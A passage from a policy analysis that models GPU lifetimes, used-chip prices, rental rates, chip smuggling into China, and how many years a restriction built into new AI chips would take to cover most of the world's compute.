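S(t) = 1 − Φ((t − mean) ÷ standard deviation)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For a six-year-old chip in the middle case, (6 − 5) ÷ 1.5 is 0.67. About 75% of the distribution lies below that, so about 25% of the chips are still in service.

| Age in years | Low (mean 3) | Middle (mean 5) | High (mean 9) | Gaming cards (mean 8) |
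|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 98% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 50% | 91% | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 4 | 25% | 75% | Nearly 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 9% | 50% | Nearly 100% | 93% |
| 6 | 2% | 25% | 98% | 84% |
| 7 | Below 1% | 9% | 91% | 69% |
| 8 | Below 1% | 2% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | Below 1% | 25% | 16% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |

The low curve is close to the unnamed architect's claim. It could be right if power shortages lead owners to scrap chips early and few people buy them second-hand, but the failure data don't support it as an estimate of how long chips physically last.

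The middle curve also overstates physical failure. It shows only a quarter of chips still working at six years, while 60% to more than 90% of the GPUs in Titan's cooler positions survived that long, despite the bad resistors. Epoch describes the 2.9- and 9-year figures as lower bounds because many of the failures were not fatal. The middle curve works better as an estimate of how long a chip stays with its first owner, or of failure and early scrapping combined.

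The high curve fits the old TPUs and Azure's retirement dates better, but it shows almost no chips failing in the first five years, and some chips always fail early from defects, accidents or poor cooling. For chips that owners keep running or resell, the true curve probably lies between the middle and high curves, with more early failures than the high curve and more chips still running at very old ages than the middle one.

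The choice of lifetime curve made little difference to Epoch's estimate of total computing power at the start of 2025, because most of the chips were young. The estimate was about 25% lower with a mean lifetime of 3 years than with 5 years, and about the same with 9 years as with 5. The choice matters much more once unrestricted chips are no longer sold, because no new ones replace those that fail.

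Gaming cards need a separate curve because most of them run far fewer hours than datacenter chips. A gaming card used four hours a day runs for about 12,000 hours in eight years, while a datacenter chip running nonstop reaches almost 44,000 in five. But gaming cards heat up and cool down more often, which strains their solder joints.

There is little evidence on how long gaming GPUs last. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* gives a life of up to eight years with proper care, but it is a general technology article, not a failure study. The gaming curve in the table uses eight years as the average, with a standard deviation of two years. This is a judgement based on gaming GPUs' light use and on the survival of datacenter chips under much heavier use. A gaming card run day and night for AI would probably age more like a datacenter chip.

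The earlier count of gaming cards assumed a lifetime of five years, not eight. Five years is closer to how long cards stay in regular use, while the eight-year curve also includes working cards that have been moved to a second computer or put in storage. Using the eight-year curve would add many cards from before 2022 to the count, but few of those have 24 GB of memory. The main exception is the RTX 3090, and under this curve about 84% of those sold in late 2020 still work.

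## Following GPUs through resale, rental and smuggling

When a GPU's first owner is finished with it, they may move it to less demanding work in the same datacenter, pass it to a rental service or broker, send it to another country, strip it for parts or shred it. Only stripping or shredding removes the chip from the installed base. Owners don't report how many chips go each way, but prices give some idea of the demand for old chips, and smuggling estimates give some idea of what happens when a rule makes chips scarce.

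### What owners do with old chips

An Nvidia spokesperson said that older chips are reused to run trained models and for general scientific computing, according to *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A large cloud company can reassign its old chips this way without selling them, as Google did with its seven-year-old TPUs.

Rental also keeps old chips in use. *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026) cites a trade report that Nvidia's T4, a datacenter chip from 2018, still rents for about 15 cents an hour.

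Other owners sell to refurbishers, which test the hardware and resell it. Laurent describes one that gives a 90-day warranty on most listings and another that covers most servers for a year. Neither warranty transfers if the buyer resells the hardware, so the next owner bears the full risk of failure.

There are no public figures for how many GPUs owners strip for parts or destroy. Most of those GPUs are probably broken, since a working chip is worth thousands of dollars. A datacenter GPU's memory is hard to reuse separately because it shares a package with the processor. The memory also loses its contents when the power goes off, so owners have less need to shred it for security.

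There are also no published figures for how many used GPUs are sold each year, at home or abroad. The number can't be very large yet, because the datacenter chips from 2022 and 2023 total only about 1.6 million H100e and most younger chips are probably still with their first owners. In 2030, the roughly 31 million H100e sold in 2026 will be four years old, so the supply of old chips could grow almost twentyfold. Today's prices are therefore a weak guide to prices in 2030.

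### What used GPUs cost in 2026

Laurent's compilation draws on forums, refurbishers and a broker called Compute Exchange. These are its main figures for 2026, with the origin of each.

| GPU | Price per GPU | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100S, 32 GB | $750–800 | August | Seller's asking price on Reddit |
| V100-class card, 32 GB | $530 to just over $600 | August | Reddit commenter describing eBay |
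| A100, 40 GB | $2,000–4,000 | August | Reddit commenter describing eBay |
| A100, 40 GB, refurbished | About $7,800 | Not stated | Hashrate Index, a trade site |
| A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | Third quarter | Compute Exchange's indicative range |
| H100, PCIe card | $16,000–20,000 | Third quarter | Compute Exchange's indicative range |
| H100, SXM5 module | $22,000–27,000 | Third quarter | Compute Exchange's indicative range |

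None of these prices is from a confirmed sale. eBay keeps records of completed sales, but it blocked Laurent's attempts to retrieve them. Compute Exchange builds its ranges from suppliers' quotes and brokers' data, which nobody outside the company has checked. The prices are also inconsistent. A refurbished 40 GB A100 costs about as much as an 80 GB one from the broker and at least twice as much as one on eBay.

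A chip's form also affects its price. A PCIe card fits a standard slot, while an SXM module needs a special server board. One Reddit commenter said 40 GB A100 modules cost as little as $2,500 because most people "can't do anything with them".

The H100 seems to have held its value. Compute Exchange's price range for a used SXM5 version is close to the $25,000 that Epoch AI uses as a typical price for a new one. In December 2025, a Reddit seller was asking $18,000 each for three unused H100 modules still under warranty. If buyers are paying the broker's prices, used H100s now cost more than unused ones did then, although a forum post and a broker's range aren't directly comparable.

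Laurent's survey leaves out gaming cards, and reliable 2026 resale prices for used 24 GB models are lacking. Rental listings are only a partial substitute. Around September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* listed an RTX 3090 from 3.9 cents an hour, an RTX 4090 from 6 cents and a V100 from 5.3 cents. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an RTX 3090 running at full power uses nearly 3 cents of electricity an hour, so the cheapest owner would have earned about a cent an hour after electricity. These seem to be the lowest offers anywhere rather than typical prices, since the same page listed an H100 from 16 cents an hour, a small fraction of what most renters pay.

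### The price of a second-hand machine

Combining these prices with the models' memory needs gives a rough cost for a machine that could run each one.

| GPUs | Model they could hold | Cost of the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| One 32 GB V100S | Qwen3.6 27B, at 4 bits | $750–800 |
| Eight 80 GB A100s | GLM-5.3, at 4 bits | $56,000–76,000 |
| Eight H100 PCIe cards | GLM-5.3-Flash, at 8 bits | $128,000–160,000 |
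| Twenty-four 80 GB A100s | Kimi K3.1 Pro | $168,000–228,000 |

The cheaper machines need more technical skill because of the older chips' weaker software support.

Assuming a used eight-GPU server costs $15,000 without its GPUs, the complete machine for GLM-5.3 would cost about $71,000 to $91,000, and the three servers for Kimi about $213,000 to $273,000. Eight new B300s would cost about $344,000 without the server but would run Kimi several times faster, so buying used saves less on the largest model than one might expect.

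GLM-5.3 is more worrying because it is strong in cybersecurity. A small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford a machine that can hold it.

Renting is cheaper for short jobs. In early September, the cloud company RunPod was charging $1.59 an hour for an A100, so eight of them cost about $305 a day. Buying the GLM-5.3 machine costs as much as eight to ten months of continuous renting, before electricity. But a rental company can identify its customers and cut them off, which is no longer possible once someone owns the machine.

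### Whether demand for old chips is weak

In the Princeton post, Mihir Kshirsagar argues that demand for old chips is too weak to support the large cloud companies' five- or six-year depreciation schedules. He doubts that there are enough buyers to absorb the supply, or that the second-hand market can sell off each generation of chips before the next one arrives. Most businesses rent their computing, and anyone buying a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise. The firms that have those things are often the ones trying to get rid of old chips.

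Kshirsagar uses rental prices as evidence because renting an old chip is a close substitute for buying one. H100 rents had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.50. On December 17, 2025, the data firm Silicon Data listed the H100 at $2.10 an hour and the A100 at $1.35. Kshirsagar concludes that renters were paying little more than the running costs, so they were getting the hardware almost free.

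That conclusion was already doubtful at the time. Even if staff, space and repairs cost several times as much as the 11 cents an hour of electricity, most of the $2.10 would be left to pay for the chip. The small price gap between the H100 and A100 is also more simply explained by their speeds, since the A100 rented for 64% of the H100's price and runs a model for a single user at about 60% of the H100's speed.

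Rents then rose in 2026.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform for computing |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| October 12–18, 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised price |

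The contract figures come from the research firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by Laurent. The Ornn figures come from 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price in October was 29% higher than the price of completed rentals, so it helps to separate the two. The apparent fall from September to October may not be real, because the figures for the two months use different measures and the October index of completed rentals was 4.6% higher than a month before.

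Kshirsagar predicted that running H100s in datacenters short of power would become untenable once Blackwell chips were plentiful. Blackwell sales have since grown greatly, but H100 rents rose. At Ornn's September prices, a B200 rented for $6.75, or about $2.67 per H100-equivalent, and customers were paying more than that for the same amount of computation on an H100.

정 attributes the rise to a shortage of Blackwell and Rubin chips, which sent customers back to the H100. Demand for older chips could weaken when the supply of new ones catches up. Kshirsagar's warning about a glut may still come true around 2030, when chips from the boom years reach the second-hand market.

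A glut would do little to reduce the number of ungoverned GPUs, though. Low resale prices hurt companies that paid full price, but they let more people buy the chips. Chips leave the installed base only when they wouldn't be worth running even if they were free, and the T4 suggests that this can take a long time.

### Why whole racks are harder to resell

Many of the chips that will reach the second-hand market around 2030 are built into systems that few people can use. Nvidia sells some Blackwell GPUs in liquid-cooled racks of 72, with fast connections that let the rack work like one large machine. A rack weighs more than a tonne and uses over 100 kilowatts. An eight-GPU H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts and usually needs only air cooling, and a single PCIe card can go into a desktop computer.

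A buyer can't break up a rack and move its GPUs to ordinary servers, because the GPUs share boards with Nvidia's own processors, and those boards depend on the rack for power, coolant and networking. A100 modules sell for low prices because they are also hard to move to ordinary servers, though less so.

There is little public evidence on rack resale because the first of these systems are still new. Most racks will probably stay in large datacenters or move to other companies with suitable buildings, which would make them easier for a regulator to find than single cards. This reasoning doesn't apply to all recent hardware, since Nvidia also sells B200s and B300s in eight-GPU servers.

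### Chips diverted to China

Smuggling is the best-studied route, although most smuggled chips are new ones that never reached their declared customer. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

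That figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which has a central estimate of 466,000 chips through the end of 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a similar number, 452,000, but in H100 equivalents. Epoch's estimate in those units is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and a third of China's.

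Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways:

1. It added up chips that court cases and news investigations allege went missing or to China, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It then adjusted for false or overstated allegations and for smuggling that nobody detected. This gave about 530,000 H100e.
2. It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one probably sold, and added something for chips that bypassed those sellers. This gave about 700,000 H100e.

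The final figure is an average of the two distributions, with more weight on the first. The two methods give fairly similar results, but both rely on a lot of guesswork. The first method depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch thinks could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Trade records provide a partial check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the missing $3.2 billion was all AI hardware at about $30,000 a chip, it would be roughly 100,000 chips, which Epoch's total would already include. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

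The number of chips that have gone to China is still unknown. Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate in early December, but McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators could not get a figure.

A separate stock of chips in Hong Kong is about as large as Epoch's whole smuggling estimate. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting there to enter mainland China, in a story reprinted by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The US government now allows H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, but China has not approved imports on a large scale because it wants to depend less on American technology. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each.

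Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with US export rules. If Nvidia delivers them all, there will be more than six times as many of these cards as smuggled chips in Epoch's count, though each card is less powerful.

### How a rule on new chips would change the market

Nobody has yet observed a market in which new AI chips carry restrictions on models and old ones don't, so the claims below are inferences, with China as the nearest comparison.

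Scarcity has raised prices in mainland China. By the end of October, sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $860,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. That is more than 750,000 yuan per GPU, including the rest of the server. Buyers may actually pay less. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) cites a university procurement result from October 21 that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (around $62,000) each. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips resell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

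The premium on unrestricted chips would probably be much smaller at first than the one Chinese buyers pay now, which exists because they have trouble getting any comparable chip. Under a rule about models, anyone could still buy a new chip, and a company that only wanted to run approved models would have no reason to prefer an old one. The premium would come from people who wanted to run a forbidden model or disliked the restriction for other reasons. But if every new chip needed a new licence each week, as in Petrie's example, many ordinary owners might pay more for an old chip to avoid the trouble.

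The large supply of unrestricted chips would also hold the premium down. A rule starting today would leave unrestricted datacenter chips equivalent to around 50 million H100s, far more than people seeking forbidden models would need. Prices would be more likely to rise years later, as old chips failed and software support ended. PCIe cards with a lot of memory would probably gain the most value, since they work in ordinary computers and are easy to move.

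Even a modest premium could keep some chips working longer. Suppose repairing a broken A100 module costs $3,000. If a working one sells for $2,500, the owner throws the broken one away, but at $5,000 the repair is worth paying for. A high enough resale price also gives owners a reason to sell, rather than scrap, working chips that use too much electricity to be profitable. Actual survival would then move from the middle survival curve towards the high one.

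Old chips would also tend to move to countries with weaker rules. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of new chips despite export controls, and used chips may be harder to track because they have had more owners. According to McGuire, the United States began requiring licences in November 2026 for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This may slow the trade. The movement wouldn't change the number of ungoverned chips worldwide, but it would leave more of them in countries where the government that made the rule has no power to inspect or retrofit them.

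## Calculating how many years new restrictions take to cover most compute

A rule on new chips covers more of the world's compute each year, as buyers add restricted chips and old chips leave service. The speed depends on how much compute companies own when the rule starts, how much they buy afterwards, how long chips last and what fraction of new chips comply. The total time also includes the lead time between the decision and the first sale of restricted chips.

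### The model

The calculation groups chips by sale date and works out how much of each group still runs t years after the rule starts. S is the survival curve and c is the fraction of new compute that complies.

- Old compute still working = the sum of (compute sold × S at its current age) for every year before the start date
- New compute still working = the same sum for every year after it
- Restricted compute, G = c × new compute still working
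- Ungoverned remainder, U = old compute still working + (1 − c) × new compute still working
- Coverage share = G ÷ (G + U)

A retrofit would move compute from U to G, and the calculation assumes that nobody does one.

### With no retirements

Suppose that no chip fails, that every new chip complies and that the rule starts at the end of 2026, when the industry will have sold about 51 million H100e. The table compares two sales paths. On the growth path, total compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, close to its recent rate. On the flat path, companies keep buying chips at their rate on the start date.

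| Years after the start | Total, growth path (million H100e) | Ungoverned share | Total, flat path (million H100e) | Ungoverned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 100% | 51 | 100% |
| 1 | 128 | 40% | 98 | 52% |
| 2 | 319 | 16% | 144 | 35% |
| 3 | 797 | 6% | 191 | 27% |

On the growth path, the ungoverned share after t years is 1 ÷ 2.5^t. It reaches 10% after ln(10) ÷ ln(2.5), or 2.5 years.

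On the flat path, yearly sales stay at their starting level, which follows from the same growth rate. A total that grows smoothly by 2.5-fold a year is expanding at any moment by ln(2.5), or 92%, of its current size per year. This puts sales at about 47 million H100e a year, and the ungoverned share after t years is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.92t). Coverage reaches 90% once companies have bought nine times the original stock, which takes almost ten years.

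The ungoverned remainder is 51 million H100e in every row of the table.

The exact growth rate matters less than whether compute grows at all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's total AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, new restrictions would take 2.1 years to cover 90% of compute. If the total only doubled each year, they would take 3.3 years.

### Adding lifetimes and slower growth

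If total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it is less than a year old at any time and another 24% is between one and two years old. So when the restrictions start, most ungoverned chips are at an age when few fail.

Sales are also unlikely to keep growing at the current rate for many years or to stop growing immediately. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the number of chips produced to grow about 1.65-fold a year through 2027 and then only about 1.25-fold, because chip factories would run short of capacity. If each chip also gets 1.35 times more efficient a year, as Dean assumed, the compute sold would grow about 1.7-fold a year after 2027. This is a useful middle scenario, though Dean's forecast has been too low so far. Dean predicted that the world would reach 40 million H100e by the end of 2026, about a fifth below the current estimate.

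The next table adds the low, middle and high survival curves, which have average lifetimes of three, five and nine years.

| Sales after the start date | Survival curve | Years to 50% coverage | Years to 90% | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 2.5-fold a year | No retirements | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| | High | 0.8 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| | Middle | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| | Low | 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Growing 1.7-fold a year | No retirements | 0.9 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
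| | High | 0.9 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| | Middle | 0.8 | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| | Low | 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Flat | No retirements | 1.1 | 9.8 | 108 |
| | High | 1.1 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
| | Middle | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| | Low | 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The rule covers half of all compute within about a year in every case, because companies are now buying almost as much compute each year as they already own. The time to reach 90% depends heavily on chip lifetimes if sales are flat, but only slightly if sales grow quickly. With flat sales, switching from the high lifetime curve to the low one shortens that time from 7.0 years to 3.1. With 2.5-fold growth, the same switch shortens it by only half a year.

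A sharper slowdown is possible. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to AI scaling, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. If sales of all AI chips slowed that much from the start date, they would grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and 90% coverage would take 4.9 years, assuming no chips are retired.

As long as every new chip complies, the ungoverned remainder depends only on the survival curve.

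| Years after the start | Low curve (million H100e) | Middle curve | High curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 50 | 51 |
| 2 | 26 | 44 | 51 |
| 4 | 6 | 26 | 50 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 6 | 44 |
| 8 | Below 0.1 | 0.4 | 26 |
| 10 | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 | 6 |

(The curves start at different levels because some of the 51 million H100e would already have left service.)

New restrictions can therefore cover most compute long before the old chips are gone. With 2.5-fold growth and the middle curve, coverage reaches 90% after 2.3 years, when 42 million H100e of ungoverned compute still works. It reaches 99% after 4.2 years, when 23 million H100e remain, more than all the compute the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

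### When some new chips don't comply

Some new chips would probably escape the rule. A country might refuse to adopt it, a manufacturer might get an exemption, or smugglers might divert chips before anyone activates the restriction. Without retirements, the ungoverned share on the growth path is then:

(1 − c) + c ÷ 2.5^t

The second term shrinks every year but the first doesn't, so coverage can never exceed c.

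Chinese chips are the most obvious gap in a rule that the United States and its allies might make. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, Huawei accounted for about 3.4% of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2025. If only Huawei's chips stayed outside the rule and Huawei's share didn't change, the rule would take 2.7 years to cover 90% of compute on the middle curve, instead of 2.3. The gap would be larger if it included every chip that goes to China, which has received about 10% of AI compute since 2022. With 10% of new compute outside the rule, coverage would approach 90% but never reach it.

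Leaks like these affect the ungoverned remainder even more. Suppose 5% of new compute doesn't comply, total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and chips follow the middle curve. Coverage still reaches 90% in 2.9 years, but by about then the non-complying new chips have as much computing power as all the surviving old ones. After five years the remainder is around 256 million H100e, of which only 14 million is from chips sold before the rule.

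### Testing the model on Nvidia's past generations

No such restrictions have ever existed, but new generations of chips have replaced old ones much as restricted chips would replace unrestricted ones. Epoch AI's data series on Nvidia's datacenter chips shows how quickly this happened. It measures computing power in 16-bit operations per second and leaves out TPUs and gaming cards.

Suppose a rule had begun with the Hopper generation, so that every Hopper chip carried a restriction and no earlier chip did.

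| Quarter | Hopper (10^20 operations per second) | Older Nvidia chips | Older chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | Almost none | 8.5 | Nearly 100% |
| Q2 2023 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 91% |
| Q4 2023 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 68% |
| Q2 2024 | 14 | 9.7 | 41% |
| Q4 2024 | 30 | 9.0 | 23% |

In two years, the ungoverned share of compute would have dropped from nearly all to less than a quarter, while the amount of ungoverned compute rose slightly, from 8.5 × 10^20 to 9.0 × 10^20 operations per second.

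Nvidia's total grew 4.6-fold over those two years. With no retirements, the model would give an ungoverned share of 22% for that growth, almost the same as the 23% in the series. The match is partly luck, because two errors cancelled out: some old chips left service, but Nvidia also kept selling them. In Epoch's sales data, it sold about 286,000 more A100s and A800s (the Chinese version) in 2023, the H100's first full year on the market.

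Ampere, the generation before Hopper, grew from 4% of the total in the second quarter of 2020, when it first appeared in the series, to 49% a year later. Hopper grew from 3% to 49% in the same length of time. A rule that began with Ampere and also covered Hopper would have covered more than 90% of the total in the second quarter of 2023, after three years. For a rule that began with Hopper, adding Epoch's later estimates of Nvidia's sales to the old stock suggests that coverage would have reached 90% around the middle of 2025, about two and a half years after Hopper first appeared in the series.

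The series is better evidence about growth than about lifetimes. Epoch assumed the middle survival curve to remove failed chips, so the decline in old compute since its peak partly reflects that assumption. Changing the average lifetime to three or nine years left the growth rate at 2.3-fold a year. Epoch also inferred the mix of chips from a database of large clusters that covers only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales, and it probably counted some resold chips twice.

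The wording of the rule can matter as much as its date. By the end of September 2024, the industry had sold about 5.0 million H100e, and a year later the total was 16.5 million. If every chip sold from October 2024 had carried a restriction, coverage would have been 70% after one year. But if only Nvidia's new Blackwell chips had carried it, coverage would have been about 35%. Over that year, Blackwell made up only half of the compute sold. Other companies' chips made up 38%, and Nvidia's older models 13%. (Epoch has since lowered its estimate for Amazon's chips, which would raise Blackwell's share slightly.)

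A restriction built into one new generation would therefore match the faster timetable only if other makers added it at about the same time and regulators banned sales of the older designs after a set date.

### How lead time changes the starting stock

If total compute keeps growing at the same rate, each year of lead time delays 90% coverage by one year but multiplies the ungoverned stock by 2.5.

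Lead time depends on what has to change. One author who consulted semiconductor companies gives separate estimates for three kinds of change:

- New firmware would realistically take one to two months.
- Adding a small controller to the circuit board could take a few months.
- Changing the chip itself would take more than two years.

The table applies these estimates, and some longer delays, to a decision made at the end of 2026. The last column assumes the middle survival curve.

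| Lead time | Ungoverned compute sold by the start date (million H100e) | Years from decision to 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (firmware) | 59 | 2.5 |
| 4 months (circuit board) | 69 | 2.7 |
| 2 years (chip, at the earliest) | 319 | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 797 | 5.3 |
| 4 years | 1,990 | 6.3 |

A three-year delay makes the starting stock about 16 times larger, which would leave hundreds of millions of H100e outside the rule. A regulator that looked only at the date of 90% coverage would miss this increase, because the coverage share would follow the same curve three years later.

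The figures for the longest delays are probably too high, because electricity could limit growth. Dean estimated that datacenters would need about 550 watts per H100e in 2027. At that rate, 797 million H100e would use about 440 gigawatts, around a third of the projected generating capacity of the United States. More efficient chips would need less, but that would still be a huge amount of power to add in three years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes a similar point about growth after 2030.

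A three-year delay would make the starting stock about eight times larger if sales instead grew 1.7-fold a year, and almost four times larger if sales were flat.

Fast growth before the start date and slow growth after it would be the worst combination. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2029 and sales then levelled off, there would be nearly 800 million H100e of old chips when a rule started at that point. The rule would take 4.4 years to cover 90% of compute on the middle curve, or 7.0 years on the high one.

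### How published timelines compare

Three published estimates split the work into development and rollout, but they don't measure the same endpoint.

| Estimate | Development | Rollout | Total | What counts as the end of rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as cited by Ansari | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years | "Sufficiently widespread" deployment |
| Petrie and Aarne | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years | Old chips are no longer useful for frontier AI development |
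| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* | 3–7 years | 3–5 years | 6–12 years | Major datacenters have replaced their chips |

The often-repeated figure of 18 months to 4 years is an estimate from CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* of how long leading firms would need for the technical work. Most of the difficulty is in making chips resist tampering or show evidence of it. CNAS's summary gives no rollout period. The further four years come from Ansari, who credits them to the same report.

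A four-year rollout is plausible if "widespread" means between 80% and 97% of compute. With no retirements, coverage after four years would be 97% if compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year and 79% if sales were flat. The middle survival curve would raise the flat-sales figure to 87%.

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which rely on a secure processor beside each AI chip. They roughly estimate that adding the design to all the leading chips would take one to four years. They took their rollout period of 2.7 to 3.9 years, counted from the launch of a new generation, from Epoch's series on Nvidia chips. At the 2.3-fold yearly growth in that series, the model gives coverage of about 89% after 2.7 years and 96% after 3.9. Their standard of "no longer useful for frontier development" is therefore close to a 90–95% coverage target.

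That standard suits a rule about training the most advanced models better than a rule about running open-weight models. FlexHEGs are mainly for the first kind of rule.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* has the longest timeline, partly because it assumes the strictest security. It cites a CNAS estimate of 4 to 8 years to develop chips that could withstand tampering by a hostile state, then subtracts about a year for progress since 2024. Counting from early 2026, the total of 6 to 12 years puts wide deployment around 2032 to 2037. Drafting the policy first would add about a year. These dates would be possible with plenty of money and the chipmakers' cooperation, neither of which exists yet.

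Its estimate of three to five years for replacing chips in major datacenters is longer than the model suggests. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry would sell as much restricted compute as the whole existing stock in about nine months. But companies would mostly add those chips to their old ones, not replace the old ones. Three to five years is more realistic for a rule that required datacenters to remove old chips.

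Epoch AI's finding that new number formats for chips took three to four years to come into widespread use is another reason for caution. Developers chose when to adopt those formats, so a legal requirement might spread faster. But a restriction would also need working software, licensing systems and regulators, so it might not take effect as soon as suitable chips are sold.

### Repeating the calculation by memory

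Coverage by memory may be the better measure for a rule about running large models. That coverage depends on how much memory new chips have per H100e of computing power.

A rule that began with Hopper would have covered memory more slowly than computing power. At the end of 2024, older Nvidia chips had 23% of the computing power but between a third and a half of the memory. This assumes that Ampere chips were all A100s with 40 or 80 GB, Volta chips had 16 or 32 GB and Hopper chips had 80 GB. The gap comes mainly from the A100, which had a lot of memory for its speed.

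Over the next few years, coverage by memory could be higher or lower than coverage by compute. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts 27,000 GB200 racks sold with 13.4 terabytes of memory each, and 21,000 GB300 racks with 20.7 terabytes each. Together they hold about 0.8 billion GB. The GB300 has about 114 GB per H100e, roughly 50% more than the GB200's 74 GB, even though both are from the same generation. If future chips have as much memory per H100e as the GB300, coverage by memory will keep up with coverage by compute or slightly exceed it.

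If restricted chips instead had half as much memory per H100e as the old stock, 90% coverage by memory would take 2.9 years on the middle curve, compared with 2.3 by compute. A long memory shortage would make such a drop in memory per H100e more likely.

### Gaming cards would take about eight years

Gaming cards are replaced much more slowly than datacenter chips. Most proposals would exempt them, which would keep their coverage at zero, but the model can also be used to estimate what would happen if a rule included them.

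Yearly sales have been roughly stable, so it is reasonable to assume that shipments stay constant and that cards follow the gaming survival curve, with an average life of eight years. Restricted cards would then make up half of all working cards after about 4 years, 90% after 8 years and 99% after almost 11. If shipments fell by a fifth, reaching 90% would take about 8.3 years.

The same times apply to cards with at least 24 GB of memory if their share of sales doesn't change. Most of today's roughly 7 million such cards would still work halfway through this period.

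The calculation also keeps the memory requirement fixed at 24 GB. If that requirement fell to 16 GB, the amount of ungoverned compute would jump, and the share covered by the restriction could fall if 16 GB cards were less likely to carry it than 24 GB cards.

### Which inputs change the answer most

The last table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline assumes that a rule starts at the end of 2026 with no lead time and full compliance, that growth is 2.5-fold, and that chips follow the middle survival curve. This timing is the best case, since no such rule is ready, but the baseline makes the effect of each change easy to see.

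| Change from the baseline | Years from decision to 90% coverage | Ungoverned compute 5 years after the decision (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14 |
| 40 or 65 million H100e at the start, instead of 51 million | 2.3 | 11 or 18 |
| Low survival curve | 2.0 | 2 |
| High survival curve | 2.5 | 48 |
| Sales grow 1.7-fold a year after the start | 3.0 | 14 |
| Flat sales after the start | 4.4 | 14 |
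| 5% of new compute doesn't comply | 2.9 | 256 |
| 10% of new compute doesn't comply | Never | 498 |
| Three-year lead time | 5.3 | 682 |

Compliance and lead time affect the coverage share most, followed by sales growth after the rule starts. When sales are growing quickly, uncertainty about GPU lifetimes changes the time to reach 90% coverage by only a few months. The size of the starting stock doesn't change that time, because sales in the model are proportional to the stock.

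GPU lifetimes strongly affect how much ungoverned compute remains. After five years, the high curve leaves about 25 times as much old compute as the low one. But lead time and compliance matter more. A three-year delay leaves almost 50 times as much ungoverned compute as the baseline, and a 5% leak leaves about 18 times as much.

Both results depend on sales continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year. If sales were flat, a 5% leak would leave about 25 million H100e after five years, less than twice the baseline. The danger from a delay or leak depends mostly on how many chips the industry sells while it lasts.

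## Bringing chips already sold under control

A regulator could act before old chips fail by requiring a retrofit, buying the chips back or ordering owners to take them out of use. The next table shows how much difference a retrofit could make. It repeats the coverage calculation for a rule starting at the end of 2026, with no chips retiring, except that some existing chips get the restriction on the first day.

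| Existing chips retrofitted on the first day | Share of existing compute | Ungoverned remainder (million H100e) | Years to 90% coverage, 2.5-fold growth | Years to 90% coverage, flat sales |
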